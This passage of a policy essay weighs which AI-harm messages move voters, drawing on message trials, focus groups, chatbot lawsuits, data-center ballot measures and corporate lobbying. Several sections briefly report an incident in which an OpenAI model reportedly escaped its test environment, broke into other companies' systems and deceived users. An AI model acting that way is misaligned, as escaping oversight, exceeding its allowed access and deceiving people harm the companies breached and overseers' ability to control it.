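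Anger was the only emotion that predicted whether participants acted. People were also more likely to act if they thought the harm was happening now, or if they were concerned for others, especially people they felt responsible for. The lab did not assign anyone to be angry, so angry people may have been those already inclined to sign. Still, the pattern is a plausible explanation for the scores, because a person can be angry at a company that raises her bill, while the prospect of extinction in some future year is more likely to make her afraid or resigned.

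The post also cites evidence from outside the trial. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI because signing a petition takes a minute and attending a protest takes most of a day.

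*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides American evidence for a similar ranking. It surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on October 20 and 21, 2025, and tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The survey used maximum difference scaling, in which each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, based on how likely the messages were to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

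Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents more often picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. It ranked worst or second worst in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth of the six themes. A message's theme mattered more than whether it described a risk, appealed to consensus or told a story.

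This method forces people to choose, so it separates messages that would all score highly if people rated them one by one. But it has no control group, and it asks people to predict what would move them, so a message about jobs could win every comparison and still persuade hardly anyone. Trippenbach and colleagues saw reason to suspect this in their focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility. This fits Battiston and colleagues' finding that a warning about jobs raised demand for intervention but not willingness to sign.

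The scores of the three messages about children varied least of any theme, and child safety was the second-best theme even among people who aren't parents. Focus group members kept returning to the suicides of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, Megan Garcia's son.

A campaign that chooses its subject by how many people worry about it may miss the one that does more to make them act. In a five-country poll that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, 60 percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. But in Social Change Lab's trial of what makes British adults act, job loss scored 20 points above relationship harms.

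Environmental harms did best by a wide margin in the British trial, but Trippenbach and colleagues did not include them in the American test. Children came second in the American test, but according to the LessWrong post, the British trial did not cover children and AI companions. The two studies therefore don't show whether a US campaign should talk about data centers or chatbots. They overlap most clearly on jobs and extinction, and jobs did much better than extinction in both.

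In the tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, not all messages about catastrophic risk scored as low as those about extinction. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, such as a terrorist using AI to make a virus, scored in the middle, and did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The researchers suspect that world tensions at the time raised these scores. *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack, can't have done so, because it came out on Netflix just after the fieldwork. The messages that scored poorly were about extinction and loss of control, which the public has to imagine without an example.

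### Why extinction messages might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. First, people avoid reminders of their own death and cling to their existing beliefs when they get one, an idea psychologists call terror management theory. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI speeds up its own development feels unrealistic to them. Third, people engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, such as a child confiding in a chatbot, than with an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

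Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed these ideas from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to AI messages. In their own results, mentioning death did not always repel people. Stories about teenage suicide drew intense interest, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality. The reluctance may be limited to thinking about one's own death or everyone's. Difficulty with exponential growth should hurt a message only if its argument depends on that growth, and a warning can leave it out.

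The lack of a personal reference point has more support. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a test in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia were each given one of several stories about AI harm. Every story increased concern, but stories with one identifiable victim increased it significantly more than stories that gave statistics. The researchers attribute this to vividness, because participants rated the stories about individuals as more vivid. That explanation is weaker than the finding, since people may call a story vivid because it moved them. The test measured concern rather than action. A campaign could still try the technique on catastrophic risk, perhaps with the story of one nurse treating the first patients infected with an engineered virus.

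*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* misreports the third barrier that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, saying that extinction leaves no survivor to root for and no community to protect. They don't make that argument, although it fits the finding about identifiable victims rather well. The post also claims that no representative US study has tested what causes people to mobilize, but the jobs experiment recruited a large US sample to match the population and offered a real petition. Because of these errors, the post's figures for the British trial deserve some caution.

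Trippenbach and colleagues discuss one exception that the psychological account allows. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, changed public opinion even though no viewer had experienced such a war. They attribute this to what viewers already knew, since many remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If they are right, warnings about loss of control should become more persuasive once people have a real case to picture. The public had no such case in October 2025, when they tested their messages, or in March 2026, when Social Change Lab ran its trial.

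### Present harms first, catastrophe second

Engagious, a firm that runs focus groups, tested messages about AI risk with and without mention of the break-in at Hugging Face (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). It held dial tests on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20, 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

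By August the full story of the break-in was public. Engagious replaced the company leaders in its message with a plain account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that participants had regarded as conjecture in July now seemed plausible, and Engagious calls the persuasive effect sizable.

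Based on these sessions, Engagious recommends that speakers begin with current problems: jobs, data centers, harm to children, loss of privacy and the feeling that AI is dehumanizing. They then describe the Hugging Face incident as a sign of problems that are just emerging. Next they turn to future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, or AI itself threatens humanity. The message ends with specific laws. These would have the Department of Energy test AI systems for risks, and require companies to report worrying incidents and keep a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. They would also tighten US export controls on AI chips, let states pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and give citizens more say over data centers.

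In Calder's district the sequence might run: "Your power bill is up. This summer an AI program broke out of its test and into another company's computers. The next one could do far worse. I'll make them test it first." The incident connects power bills to catastrophic risk, which would otherwise seem unrelated, and gives viewers a real event instead of a forecast. But a thirty-second ad has room for about 75 words, fewer than 20 for each step, so the sequence may suit a speech, a town hall or a doorstep conversation better than television.

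Wording also mattered. Participants in July did not accept that AI was making people dumber, because those who used it didn't think it had made them dumber. The word "dehumanizing" did much better in August, especially with liberals. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific rules than "more regulation", because they mistrust bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that government would enforce the rules competently, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators.

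In July, participants supported all six laws whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, which complicates the case for the sequence. If that holds for voters in general, Calder doesn't need to persuade anyone about extinction to win support for testing frontier models. The warning might still help by making people care more about a law they already approve of, but Engagious does not report whether it did. Support for AI regulation is already high, so a campaign gains more from making the issue matter to voters than from adding a few points of agreement.

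The August result is not proof, partly because Engagious gives no group sizes or dial scores. A focus group usually has around ten people, so if each of the four kinds of participant filled one group per round, about 40 people took part each time. One unusually persuasive person in a group of ten can sway the rest. No control group heard a different script on the same evening, so the comparison is between July's participants and August's.

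Besides swapping the company leaders for the incident, Engagious changed the script's argument about people getting dumber and added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films. The admission may have disarmed people who would otherwise have raised the objection themselves, and it could account for part of the improvement. Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that such films make AI takeover look like fantasy, but in these sessions the films seem to have helped people engage with the subject.

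Engagious began its research believing that a speaker had to start with current concerns, and its summary describes no group that heard about catastrophe first, so the benefit of that order remains an assumption. Calder's staff could test it by randomly showing voters one of four ads: the full sequence, the same content with the catastrophe first, the everyday harms alone, or a coffee ad as a control. If the everyday harms alone did as well as the full sequence, the catastrophe warning would not be winning her any votes, though she might have other reasons to give it.

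The Hugging Face story also benefited from weak opposition. Engagious tested a "techno-optimistic" script against its own, and participants did not believe the script's promises about health, food production and the economy. They also rejected the idea of AI as an infinitely patient tutor for children. Leading the Future would not have to rely on those promises. Some of the conservative men raised its argument about China unprompted, worrying that the United States would bind itself while China did not. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. That might answer the objection, but no member of Congress can promise such an agreement alone.

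### Does a warning about extinction cost anything?

This sequence would be risky if talk of catastrophe made people forget the earlier concerns about child safety and power bills. Critics have long suspected that extinction warnings distract people from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about its present effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits.

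Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risk without reducing concern about present harms. Participants were also much more concerned about present harms than about existential ones. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi argued that the public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The result removes one objection to mentioning catastrophe in a campaign. It also shows that extinction warnings can raise concern about extinction, despite their low scores in the message comparisons. The British trial suggests that this concern produces less action than other concerns do.

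The result covers how individual people feel after reading headlines. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the experiments, they leave open whether extinction warnings draw institutions' agendas, funding and regulators' attention away from present harms. One subject can also crowd out another because a campaign has limited time. When Calder talks about runaway AI, she has less time to talk about the electricity bill, even if viewers remain just as worried about it.

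### From British adults and focus groups to American voters

The finding most likely to carry over is that messages about extinction do worse than messages about jobs. Two organizations found this, in Britain and the United States, using a randomized trial and a forced-choice survey. Trippenbach and colleagues also had no motive to play down extinction, since they regard it as a real danger and say such warnings moved them to act. But both studies took place before the public knew of the Hugging Face break-in. Participants in Engagious's August dial tests heard about it, and their reactions suggest the gap may have narrowed, though the tests don't show by how much. The tests also took place before Coxon's resignation in September.

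Messages about environmental harms probably move Americans in the same direction as they moved people in the British test. In 2025, Abel Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, and his colleagues ran a randomized test on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Messages about AI's damage to the environment raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidizing AI, and it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. The test did not compare the environment with other harms, so it can't show whether the environment would also be the most persuasive subject in the United States. Americans' opposition to data centers suggests that it would do well, though people who oppose a data center near their homes may not want laws on AI itself.

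Brodeur's finding about messengers is compatible with the dial tests, in which conservatives rejected the company leaders, though the two seem to conflict. Scientists and journalists are outsiders, whereas Musk, Altman and Amodei were warning about products they sell, and a listener may reasonably wonder why they keep selling them. Neither study tested an employee who gave up his equity before speaking out, as Coxon did.

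Groups within one country can respond very differently to the same statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares responses to the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70 percent of US voters agreed, but only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in a survey the following year. Differences between countries may matter less. The jobs experiment found no significant differences between Americans, Germans and Italians, or between the left and the right. Campaigns should be more careful about differences between groups of voters, such as the greater appeal of weapons messages to Trump supporters.

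Most of the AI messages have been tested only once, and research on climate messages gives a reason to wait for repeat studies before trusting these rankings too far. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) reran tests of three highly cited messaging strategies and found limited evidence that they were persuasive. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans, and only six had significant effects, despite years of academic attention to these strategies.

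None of these studies measured votes, and a petition is a poor substitute. People can sign a petition and still vote for anyone, but voting for Calder because of AI means giving up whatever her opponent offers on other issues. Battiston and colleagues cite earlier research in which voters rewarded candidates less for promising to protect workers from AI or automation than for promising to protect them from offshoring. Perhaps voters find it easier to blame politicians when a factory moves abroad than when technology replaces workers.

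The studies also didn't show people two candidates with clearly different positions on AI. Such a test could show whether AI ranked low in voters' decisions in 2026 because they didn't care about it or because the candidates sounded alike. Researchers would describe the same two candidates to everyone, but the candidates would have identical AI policies in one version and opposing policies in the other. If AI mattered much more to people's choices in the version with opposing policies, the candidates' similarity would explain at least part of AI's low ranking. Reliably detecting a 3-point effect on vote choice would take about 4,400 people in each group, more than Social Change Lab had in its entire trial.

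## What do children, jobs, power bills and corporate power each offer a campaign?

A message can test well and still be of little use to a candidate, because the test doesn't require her to propose a remedy or answer an opponent. Before building a campaign on a near-term harm, Calder would want to know what examples of it people in her district can point to, whom she can blame, which remedy she can promise, where an opponent could attack her and what the industry will offer instead. During 2026, technology companies made voters substantial offers, such as paying for the power their data centers use and building a safer chatbot for teenagers, and these weakened some messages much more than others.

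### Children

Of the four issues, child safety gives a candidate the most specific harm. Families had filed dozens of suits against OpenAI by October 2026, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) follows some of them into a San Francisco court, where they are testing whether the law can hold the company responsible. A candidate in Colorado can talk about a family from the state, that of Cynthia Montoya of Thornton, whose daughter Juliana started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year (McQue, 2026, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*).

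Adam Raine's parents blame OpenAI for his suicide, and the company disputes this. Their complaint, according to Fortune (2025), alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations with ChatGPT had become but did not end them, because the company put continued engagement ahead of his safety. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the court the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back years before he first used it. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line repeatedly and still carry on the conversation each time. It is much harder to establish that those conversations caused his death, so an opponent could challenge a candidate who states it as fact.

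State attorneys general can avoid that difficulty by suing under consumer protection laws. They generally have to show that a company misled its customers, which is easier than proving what caused one death. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under these laws. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they accuse the company of letting people believe that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while it undermined safety in pursuit of profit. They also say that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, preys on teenagers and coaches people to hurt themselves or others.

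All of these officials except Arizona's are Republicans (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026), so a Republican candidate can attack OpenAI over children without leaving her party's mainstream. But Bernard and Hendrix, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), note that the states share the same counsel and that large passages of their complaints are identical, so the eight suits do not amount to eight separate investigations.

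Besides harm to children, the states accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models, which one complaint calls "cyberhacking agents", that broke into other companies and lied to users. Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The lawyers use the same theory for these claims as for those about children, accusing OpenAI of knowing about a danger and telling the public that its product was safe. A candidate could use that argument to connect teenagers' chatbots to loss of control in two sentences.

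The states' litigation against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a precedent for the OpenAI cases. It began in 2023 with 42 attorneys general, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children, ending claims from nearly every state. If the OpenAI cases take as long, they will still be in the news during the 2028 campaign.

Candidates can also copy existing bills and laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in one year. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a company to tell users that a companion chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think it was. The company must also publish a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured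 by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law requires reminders only when a company knows the user is a minor. This leaves a large gap, because a 14-year-old who enters a false birth date may never see one. The law also exempts many video game characters and smart speakers. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill lost some supporters because amendments added those exemptions and replaced outside audits with reporting by the companies themselves.

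SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, is stricter. It requires companies to determine a user's age and submit to independent audits. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law also limits how long minors can talk to a chatbot and requires companies to alert parents when the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. California named the law after Adam Raine.

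The federal proposal is simpler to explain to voters at the door. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want to ban AI companions for minors. According to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Hawley's office, the bill would also require chatbots to tell all users that they are not human, and would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on April 30 while parents who had lost children watched. Two months later the full Senate had still not voted on it.

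*The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that the ban would override free speech and leave parents no say, and that some companions help minors as tutors or coaches. The bill would also rely on age verification, which in practice means checking adults too. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's wording overly broad. These are respectable objections, but an opponent would have to make them to an audience that has just heard about a teenager's death.

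OpenAI responded differently, by endorsing a bill. The company had been easy to criticize in October 2025 when, less than a day after Newsom vetoed a bill on companion chatbots and minors, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, drew attention to the timing. By August 2026 OpenAI had a separate product for teenagers. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI places users in it automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. Two weeks later, O’Leary's *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety* (2026) announced that the company backed SB 1119, which Bauer-Kahan had helped write.

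OpenAI may have received something in return. Legislators amended SB 1119 on Friday, August 28, three days before they passed it, and one change narrowed the situations in which families can sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* cites a Politico report that Altman had tried to speak to the governor that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly, and nobody has shown that Altman's approach led to the amendment. OpenAI's letter of support to Newsom is also dated August 28 (OpenAI, 2026). Google has been active too, and McQue reports that tech companies are trying to write state chatbot rules that exempt some of their main products.

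Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families, said in October that some of the new product's protections do not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers something safe. The group's *ChatGPT for Teens* also explains that, by design, parents get no notifications unless they have created and linked an account, so the protection is weakest for children whose parents are least attentive.

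Still, OpenAI's change of position creates a problem for a campaign. Child safety is a weak message mainly because almost everyone agrees with it. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, courted data centers for years as lieutenant governor. In July 2026, he and a Democrat introduced a bill to require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots from having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). A voter who cares about chatbots could reasonably be satisfied with him. Child safety may be the best of the four subjects for passing a law, but it may also be among the worst for telling candidates apart.

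### Jobs

Nearly all voters have a job, had one, or have a child who will need one, while most don't know a teenager whom a chatbot has harmed. The young union members Andrew Mamo met in Michigan could describe a harm that had not yet happened to them. Candidates can also use the industry's own statements against it. At the Newsweek discussion after the midterms, Mamo argued that technology executives had publicly warned about widespread displacement without explaining what ordinary people would gain.

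It is less clear whom to blame. When an insurer in Calder's district replaces its claims staff with software, the insurer makes the decision and an AI developer in San Francisco sells it the software. The insurer may be one of the district's largest employers, and criticizing it could frighten the people who still work there. Calder could blame the developer instead, but a voter may ask what law would have stopped the sale.

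In 2026, the moderator asked Mamo, who had just spent a campaign season advising Democrats, how policymakers could respond to workers' fears. He said, "I don't think we have a robust policy response set of answers yet." Mills reports that Mamo suggested training programs and possibly rules on AI-related layoffs, but conceded that such rules would be hard to enforce. Nick Penniman, who founded the political reform group Issue One, doubted that the universal basic income payments under discussion would be large enough.

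Enforcement is hard, and estimates of AI layoffs are disputed, because both depend on employers' explanations for job cuts, which can be unreliable. Suppose a call center lays off 120 of its 400 workers in a year when it bought software that answers routine calls and also lost its biggest client. Managers may credit AI for all 120 cuts to impress investors, or blame the lost client to avoid a fight with the union. A tally of company announcements would record either 120 AI layoffs or none, and the true figure is probably somewhere between. If Congress required a year's severance pay for workers whom AI replaces, managers would have a strong reason to mention only the client.

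A count of layoffs also misses jobs that employers never advertise. If the call center keeps all 400 workers but stops hiring, AI has caused no layoffs, yet a 20-year-old looking for a first job is worse off. The Michigan union members and the Stanford programmers feared something closer to this than to mass layoffs. A candidate who cites a layoff total leaves out people like them, and even a perfect law on layoffs would not help them.

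The industry's answer has been thin. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* mentions that companies are expanding workforce programs, mostly to win over towns where they want to build. President Trump says communities should welcome data centers for their jobs and investment, but this is less persuasive because voters describe the buildings as places where nobody works. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has also undercut the argument. *The year tech started losing* (Weigel, 2026) quotes him telling CNBC in August that, after deportations and the closing of the border, "we don't need to produce as many jobs".

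Because the companies have offered workers so little, any candidate can still campaign on the workers' grievance. But she has little to promise them either, which may be part of why the warning about jobs that Battiston and colleagues tested didn't make people more willing to sign a petition. Weigel thinks voters in 2026 were looking for candidates who would protect what they have, including jobs, homes and time. If he is right, Calder could promise to defend a particular group of workers, such as the nurses at the county hospital, with a rule that a human must make certain decisions. The promise would be small, but she could keep it, and her constituents could check whether she had.

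### Power bills and data centers

Households see this harm as a dollar amount on their monthly power bill, but the bill doesn't show how much of that amount is due to a data center. A large new customer can raise or lower other customers' bills.

Suppose a utility spends $500 million a year on its power plants and lines, and its customers use 5 billion kilowatt-hours. Leaving fuel aside, it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a household that uses 900 a month pays $90. A data center then opens and uses another 2.5 billion a year. The table shows what happens to that household under different assumptions, all of them invented.

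| What happens | Cost to recover from customers | Household's monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $500 million over 5 billion kWh | $90 |
| New equipment costs $100 million a year, and everyone shares it | $600 million over 7.5 billion kWh | $72 |
| New equipment costs $400 million a year, and everyone shares it | $900 million over 7.5 billion kWh | $108 |
| The data center pays for the $400 million itself, and nothing else | $500 million over 5 billion kWh | $90 |
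| Everyone shares the $400 million, then the data center closes | $900 million over 5 billion kWh | $162 |

In the second row, the data center lowers the household's payment by 20 percent because the old costs are spread over more electricity. In the third, it raises the payment by 20 percent. The result depends on how much new equipment the utility has to build and on who pays for it, which state regulators largely decide. The last row shows why some communities ask for guarantees in advance. The example leaves out the regional market price, which can rise for all buyers if a data center buys from that market and no new plants open to serve it.

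A rising bill near a new data center therefore proves little by itself, since fuel prices and storm repairs raise bills too. Calder could safely say that families shouldn't pay for a data center's power lines, but she would be taking a risk if she told the couple at the kitchen table that the data center outside had caused their increase, unless the state's regulators had said so.

Several Democrats used the safer version in 2025. *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) describes how Abigail Spanberger, who won the governorship of Virginia, called on tech companies to pay their "fair share" to strengthen the grid. Mikie Sherrill, who won in New Jersey, supported a law to make data centers help fund grid improvements. Goldman acknowledged that no exit polls showed whether voters had data centers in mind, so these victories show only that candidates can win while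 using this message.

This message also offers the widest choice of people to blame. A candidate can attack the developer, the utility, the regulators or any politician who welcomed the project, and politicians in both parties had done so. In Texas the Democratic nominee for governor attacked the Republican incumbent over data centers, while in Pennsylvania the Republican challenger accused the Democratic governor of "rolling out the red carpet". Both governors responded by moving toward restrictions. In July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, went further and imposed the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centers.

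Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon have responded by signing President Trump's ratepayer-protection pledge, which commits them to pay for the power generation and grid upgrades their projects require. If they all keep their word, the household in the example pays $90 instead of $108, and the candidate who promised to make data centers pay their own way already has what she asked for. She can offer to write the pledge into law, but her opponent can agree to that too. A Republican operative told Axios that, with the pledge in place, the winning message was simple: "Not a single shovel should go into the ground" if a data center takes resources from the community.

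The pledge doesn't address everything people dislike about data centers. If the Salata Institute's polling is right that people mainly judge whether a data center will make their town a better place to live, opposition will outlast the complaint about bills. The pledge divides people who want the companies to pay from people who don't want the data center built. A campaign that talks only about money may lose its argument while most of its supporters are still angry.

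### Forty votes against data centers

In the midterms on November 3, 2026, voters chose to limit data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the issue. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) breaks the results down by type, and the table condenses its list.

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | All approved |
| Partial bans, many of them covering only large data centers | 12 | All approved |
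| Six-month pauses on development | 3 | All approved |
| Rules on zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | All approved |
| Non-binding statements against data centers | 2 | Both approved |
| Non-binding statements in favor of data centers | 7 | All rejected |
| Permissions for particular sites or projects | 6 | All rejected |
| A review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Rejected, the only result that favored developers |

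Nine of the measures were nonbinding, and four of the six votes on sites were in Wilmington, Ohio, which rejected four separate rezonings. The results were still a defeat for developers, because 17 communities or parts of communities banned data centers in some form, and voters had also opposed data centers in all six measures earlier in the year.

These results are poor evidence of what Americans think about AI, partly because of how the questions got onto the ballot. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) cites a September count in which 31 of 38 measures had qualified through citizen petitions. People collect signatures where they are already angry and organized. A town that was glad to have a data center had no reason to hold a vote, so it doesn't appear among the 41. A candidate can learn from the results that organized local opponents usually win, but not that 40 out of 41 American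 towns would vote the same way.

Nearly half of the measures were in Ohio, and none was statewide. Opponents in Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts but failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July. They now hope for a vote in 2027. A statewide vote would be a better test because it would include people who live nowhere near a proposed site.

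Some of the contests were also one-sided. When Monterey Park, California, voted on a ban, the developer had already withdrawn and nobody formally opposed the measure, according to Governing. Voters had heard their neighbors argue against data centers and very little in reply. An industry group, the Data Center Coalition, complained afterwards that the result made the area look "closed for business".

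The bigger difficulty is that the ballot was about a local data center rather than AI itself. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day can vote against a data center because of the noise. Blocking it also does nothing to ease fears of extinction, because the company can build in another county and train the same model. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) argues that data centers have become a proxy for anxiety about AI. Opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in the whole of 2025. That growth suggests that the opposition is about more than zoning. But more voters in the TrueDot survey worried about power bills than about the harms of AI, so opposition to data centers is only a loose proxy for anxiety about AI.

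Mamo was wary of reading a national mandate into the results, since some regions want the economic development. A House candidate would find it hard to run on a ban in a district where one town has banned a data center and another is competing for one. The message "Make them pay" would work in both towns, which is presumably why the companies offered to pay.

### Corporate power

The harm from corporate power is the hardest of the four to show, because people can't directly see how much influence a company like OpenAI has. Campaigns therefore have to point to it through other complaints, which are easy to find. Hawley has warned about a "concentration of capital, information, and political power without precedent" in a handful of companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, says that big tech companies have "too much power over our economy, our society, and our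 democracy". Brookings quotes both to show that the worry crosses party lines, though neither quotation includes a remedy.

Campaign money provides the link to corruption. Guardrails Alliance tells donors that "AI billionaires are buying our elections", and it can name them. Campaigns can also cite lobbying, such as Altman's attempt to reach Newsom the week legislators narrowed families' right to sue. The parties' conduct gives them another example. The committee that works to elect Republican senators privately warned AI companies that a defeat for Husted could reduce support for data centers across the country, and it pressed them to improve their messaging. Hochul called this "wildly inappropriate". One Republican operative complained that party groups were trying to "shake down" tech companies for donations while doing too little to help candidates under attack.

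Public subsidies and utility contracts connect corporate power to the cost of living. Peter Hubbard, one of the two Democrats who won seats on Georgia's utility commission in 2025, complained that big tech companies were getting "sweetheart deals" while residents paid much higher rates. Voters in Perry, Ohio, approved a rule requiring developers of very large data centers to give the community financial guarantees before they can get certain tax incentives. Voters could support the rule without a theory of monopoly because they could see that a rich company wanted a tax break and that the town might be left with the loss.

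Far more voters in the NBC exit poll gave weight to corruption and the cost of living than to AI, so a candidate who presents AI as an example of both doesn't have to make people care about a new issue. But the candidate may then be able to neglect AI once elected without losing those voters' support. If a voter supports Calder because she seems honest and will fight high prices, Calder could spend her term on drug prices and stock trading by members of Congress without disappointing that voter.

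The remedies that go with this message are either very ambitious or out of a single member's reach. Penniman wants comprehensive federal oversight, with product-liability rules and a dedicated agency that could evaluate AI systems before companies release them. He understood the idea of starting with children but thought events would move too quickly for an issue-by-issue approach. Promising to get AI money out of politics sounds simpler, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United* blocks limits on outside spending. Calder can refuse donations from AI executives but not help from a super PAC, so her opponent could point to ads that support her and ask who paid for them. If Public First bought the ads, some of its funding would have come from Anthropic.

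Companies have two main replies. The first is to ask for regulation. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that the company endorsed four state bills, covering independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, companion chatbots and biological threats, and urged Congress to set mandatory rules for advanced AI. This makes it harder to say that OpenAI wants no rules. Penniman, unimpressed, summed up the industry's message as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really." Endorsements like these can also strengthen the populist message, because lawmakers usually listen to a company that supports a bill when they decide its wording.

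The second reply is prosperity. Weigel notes that industry stocks have surged since Trump took office, so anyone with an index fund is better off. The retired couple in Calder's ad may well own one through a pension plan, and may not want Calder to break up the companies in it. Businesses can also avoid the argument by advertising on other issues. The cryptocurrency industry has spent tens of millions of dollars on elections with ads that don't try to sell voters on crypto, and an AI super PAC can do the same with ads about immigration or taxes.

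### If the companies keep their promises

If by 2028 every chatbot had effective protections for teenagers and every data center paid for its own power, campaigns on child safety and electricity bills would have succeeded and would have little left to say. The jobs message would still have an audience, and campaigns might have a remedy to offer by then. The corporate power message would also survive, since its supporters could ask why a few companies had been in a position to grant these things as favors. A committee that wants AI to matter in several elections might therefore prefer the corporate power message, while a candidate who needs one clear promise by November would probably prefer children or power bills.

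| | Children | Jobs | Power bills and data centers | Corporate power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What voters can point to** | Named teenagers who died | Layoffs nearby, fewer openings for the young | A higher bill, a building next door | Super PAC donors, tax breaks, lobbying |
| **Whom to blame** | Chatbot companies | Employers or AI developers | Developers, utilities, officials who approved the project | AI executives and politicians who take their money |
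| **Remedy to promise** | Age checks, audits, a ban on companions for minors | Training, severance or notice rules, all contested | Make data centers pay, or pause or ban them | Liability, a federal regulator, refusing AI donations |
| **Industry's answer** | Teen versions of chatbots, support for some laws | Workforce programs, promises of new jobs | A pledge to cover power and grid costs | Calls for national rules, rising stock prices |
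| **Weak point** | Opponents can agree, so candidates sound alike | No agreed remedy, and no reliable count of the harm | Effect on bills varies, and payment may settle the complaint | Abstract, and AI can drop out of the argument |

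## What is the case for campaigning on extinction and loss of control?

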